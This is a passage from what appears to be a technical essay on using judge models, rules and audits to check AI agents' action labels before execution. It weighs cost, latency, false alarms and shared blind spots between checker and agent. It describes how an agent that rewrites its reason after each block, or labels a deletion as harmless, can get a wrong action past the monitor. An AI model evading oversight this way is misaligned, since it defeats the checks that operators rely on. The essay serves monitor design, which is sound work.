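Two hundred actions is a long session. In Bobadilla and colleagues' completed runs, the median number of tool calls was 8 for one model and 16 for the other, and the longest run had 144. A shorter session produces fewer false alarms, but the share of alarms that are correct stays the same unless the share of wrong labels changes.

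### Calls, seconds and prices

The methods differ most in how many model calls they need:

| Method | Calls per action | Calls for 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in ordinary code | 0 | 0 |
| One judge call on the label and reason | 1 | 200 |
| Quick verdict, with a second call for flagged actions | about 1.1 | about 220 |
| Claim by claim, for a reason with three claims | up to 4 | up to 800 |
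| Resampling the label, 20 runs each of two versions | 40 | 8,000 |

The third row assumes that the first call flags about as many sound actions as auto mode's first stage does. Auto mode's second call takes less compute than it might seem, because both stages read the same input and Anthropic can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing. The claim-by-claim figure includes one call to split the reason into claims and one call to check each claim.

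Resampling is too slow to run before each action. Every rerun sends the agent's full context to the agent's own model. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed an agent running on GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step, so 40 reruns in sequence would take two and a half minutes. Running them in parallel would be faster but cost the same.

A single judge call usually takes between a tenth of a second and two seconds. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* reviews each step in 1.57 seconds, about 42% of the agent's own time. It writes a decision, a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the user. On the same hardware, Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds but returned only a verdict. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check and 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of total task time. Over the 200-action session, 0.6 seconds per check adds two minutes and 1.57 seconds adds a little over five.

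Checks with several steps take longer. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), averages 3.6 model calls per case. It took 2.9 seconds with a small hosted model and 7.5 seconds with one that the researchers ran themselves. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails for agents that act in a simulated physical world. It gives the guardrail's own time over a whole episode of safe tasks:

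| How the guardrail decides | Example | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Matches fixed rules | AgentSpec | 0.00 s |
| Calls one specially trained model per check | Llama Guard, EMBGuard | 0.12–0.60 s |
| Has a model turn the rules into logic for each scene | RoboGuard | 7.59 s |
| Has several model agents debate | MADRA | 9.72 s |
| Has a model reason about every low-level action | RoboSafe | 22.81 s |

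Writing out the reasoning takes up much of a reasoning guard's time. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to reason in its internal states instead. The 8-billion-parameter version screened a text in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a guard of the same size that writes its reasoning first, and its mean F1 was about one point higher. Producing an explanation takes another 245 milliseconds, but this is needed only when someone wants to read it. These figures are for moderating text, so they don't show that the method would work as well on an agent's log.

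A single model call costs little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges that applied written criteria to the same texts, giving 5,003 verdicts each. One of the two cheapest was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Its 5,003 verdicts cost $0.063 in total. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 66 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times. At these rates, 200 verdicts cost about a quarter of a cent with Jev and between 7 and 82 cents with the language models. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in 4 of 27 comparisons. A grounding check would often cost more, because an agent's log can be much longer than these texts.

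One call per action is therefore affordable for most agents that already take several seconds per step. False alarms are the harder constraint.

### The argument that checking is impractical

A skeptic can accept this overhead and still argue that semantic verification won't work. Competent people apply vague labels such as "cleanup" differently, so there are no agreed answers to test a check against. Even a check with a low error rate will make mistakes over a long session. The checker is also a language model, so it will tend to miss the same faults as the agent.

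How often annotators agree, which is evidence of how vague a label is, depends on what the label describes. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators who rated the same agent runs agreed on 98.6% of flags for misuse of a tool and 91.5% of ratings of a tool call's risk, but on only 49.6% of ratings of the agent's helpfulness. High agreement is easier to reach on a rare flag, because two people who never raise it always agree. But *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) still found high agreement after correcting for chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 among three annotators who labelled 2,264 actions by computer-using agents as aligned with the task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action.

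Annotators match a benchmark's final labels less often when those labels require a diagnosis. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of a risk and on the harm it caused, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped three samples because the agent's action fitted several action types equally well.

A designer can define labels by observable conditions. For example, a call could count as "cleanup" if the harness recorded the agent creating every item the call deletes and has recorded no changes to those items by anyone else since. Two people checking the same record would seldom disagree about whether a call meets that definition. This method can't separate "verify" from "test-hypothesis", but the distinction doesn't affect an approval rule that treats both as read-only.

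People also disagree about whole runs. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a run was safe or unsafe in 128 of 160 cases (80%). A GPT-5.4 judge agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other, and matched 85.2% of the verdicts on which both annotators agreed. A joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), describes a kind of hard case in which an agent starts to carry out a malicious request, then pauses to ask for clarification. Judges and people could agree on what had happened but disagree about whether it was safe.

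Disagreement about borderline cases doesn't prevent testing on clear ones, so a natural approach is to have people label a sample and settle their differences. Bobadilla and colleagues' two raters agreed on 46 of 49 runs before discussion (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72) and resolved the other three together.

A random sample of actions measures false alarms better than missed faults. If a check flags none of n sound actions, its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 370 sound actions with no false alarms would put the rate under the 0.81% threshold. But in the invented setting, 1,000 randomly chosen actions would contain only about ten wrong labels. If the check caught eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 44% to 97%. An annotator who misjudged just 2% of the sound actions would also report about 20 faults that don't exist. To measure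 the catch rate, an operator has to collect known faults or plant them.

False alarms add up over a long session, but in auto mode each one normally causes only one retry, in which the agent uses the reason for the denial to look for a safer way to proceed. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and brings in a person, or ends the process if nobody is there. Even at a 5% false-positive rate, the 200-action session would average 11.5 blocks, counting both true and false alarms, which is below the limit of 20. But three denials in a row are more likely than they would be if errors were independent, because a retry usually resembles the action that was just wrongly blocked.

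Retries also help wrong labels get through. A check that misses 20% of faults passes a mislabelled call 20% of the time. If the agent rewrites its reason after each block and the check judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. A harness can prevent some of this by storing its denials. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that supervises each file access and network request made by a coding agent's tools. The system stores every verdict for the rest of the run, so an identical request gets the same answer without another call to the judge.

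### When checker and agent make the same mistakes

Shared blind spots are the most serious of the four objections, because they lower the catch rate on the errors the agent actually makes. A judge that catches 80% of typical mistakes may catch far fewer of this agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring Pr(V | W), the probability that the verifier accepts the worker's actual errors.

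Rao and Callison-Burch found that very different kinds of judge make strongly correlated errors. On 84 items where Jev had been most confident in a wrong answer, three language models repeated that answer 96.0% of the time, although independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated it 94.8% of the time. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. But some of these errors may reflect disputed labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed.

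*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes missed that steps had been left out. But a low overlap doesn't show that errors are independent. If "overlap" means the number of errors both judges make divided by the number at least one makes, two judges with independent errors and the same error rate e would overlap by e/(2 − e), which is 11% when e is 20%. An overlap of 16% or 21% could therefore still mean that the judges tend to fail on the same cases.

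The usual remedy is a checker from another model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The two reviews in the mixed pair also found more of the same errors than chance would predict. Separately they found 56 and 64 errors, and independent reviewers with those rates would have found about 96 between them, rather than 85.

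Song's results are tentative. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The same-model reviews also varied widely between runs, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The reviewers from other model families raised false alarms, sometimes flagging real features or tools as nonexistent. An operator could see the same problem if the judge is older than the software the agent uses.

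Combining judges from several model families helps somewhat. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), the distortions of four judges partly cancelled out, but the judges split two against two on 27% of conversations, so the result depended on how the researchers counted ties. The judges also did not reliably favor their own family. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient toward a Claude agent's failures, but GPT-5 mini was harsh on GPT-4o's.

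Giving the judge different evidence may help more than using a different model as the judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a worker and a judge that agree because both rely on one outdated source. Similarly, if the agent relies on an incorrect note in the folder that reads "scratch files, safe to delete", a judge from any model family that reads the same note may make the same mistake. A judge with the harness's own list of who created each file could detect the error.

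### Checking fewer actions

A check is worth running on an action if the loss it prevents exceeds what it costs. Let L be the loss from a wrong label that gets through, c the cost of the check and F the cost of a false alarm. The condition is

psL > c + (1 − p)fF.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 1.2 seconds per judge call. Assume that a false alarm wastes 30 seconds, that every second of delay counts equally, that 1% of labels are wrong (p = 0.01), and that the check catches 80% of those (s = 0.8). A check with a 5% false-alarm rate then saves time overall if a wrong label wastes more than about 5.6 minutes on average. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 2.7 minutes. Deleting a colleague's measurements wastes far more time than that, while labeling a file read "verify" instead of "collect-info" wastes almost none.

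An obvious way to do less checking is to check only actions that nobody can undo. Suppose 20 of the 200 actions are irreversible, and one of the two wrong labels is among them. The 5% check then averages 0.8 true alarms and 0.95 false ones, so about 46% of its alarms are right, compared with 14% when it checks every action. It misses the other wrong label, but someone can reverse that action later. Auto mode similarly lets edits inside the project run unchecked, because version control keeps the old text.

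The harness should use the tool and the command to decide which actions are irreversible. If it relied on the agent's label, an agent that labeled a deletion "collect-info" would escape the check. Broad exemptions are also dangerous. Auto mode drops any existing rule that lets all Python commands run when a user switches it on, because that rule would keep the most harmful commands from reaching the classifier.

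Ordinary code can settle many of the remaining cases. In Sequeira and colleagues' system, a small statistical classifier and a list of trusted values decide most actions by the source of each argument, and only 3.1% go to a judge model. That cuts the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073. The full system blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of harmless runs, compared with 95.4% and 2.0% for the judge alone. The speedup depends on familiar tasks, and on tasks unlike those it had learned from, the system stopped 35.6% of harmless runs. *ToolFence* (2026) likewise sends a call to a model only when the call doesn't match an approved plan, and its tasks took 1.63 times as long as unguarded ones.

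Stored approvals save calls too, but they can go out of date. *AgentBouncer*'s judge may approve changes to everything in a temporary folder at once, assuming that an approval stays valid for the whole run. If the user then saves notes in that folder, the agent can delete them without another check.

Auditing a random sample afterwards fails the first requirement because the actions have already run. It also finds few individual faults. An audit of 20 of the session's 200 actions has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two wrong labels. Audits are more useful for estimating how common wrong labels are. Over 50 such sessions, auditing one action in ten would include about ten of the 100 wrong labels, enough for a rough estimate. Auditors can also use methods that are too slow for a gate, such as resampling. Bobadilla and colleagues' checker can run again on a stored journal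 without the agent or any model, so an auditor can start with the calls whose effects contradict their labels and add a random sample of the rest. The operator should repeat the audit after changing the agent's model, because the judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* made different errors on different agents.

The remaining option is to refer a case to a person when the check is uncertain, as the guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* does when it chooses "ask" instead of "execute" or "refuse". The verdict still comes before the action, and people review only the doubtful cases. This works only if the check is less confident when it is wrong. On six of seven sets of graded items, Jev's confidence gave some indication of whether Jev was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70, but on the seventh it gave none. The errors that other judges repeated most often were among Jev's most confident, so a confidence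 threshold would never refer them to a person.

Fixed rules can refer to a person some of the cases that a check on confidence would miss. For example, when a call labelled read-only contains a command such as "rm", the harness could ask a person about it instead of refusing it. Such referrals have to stay rare, because the testers in Anthropic's study blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests.
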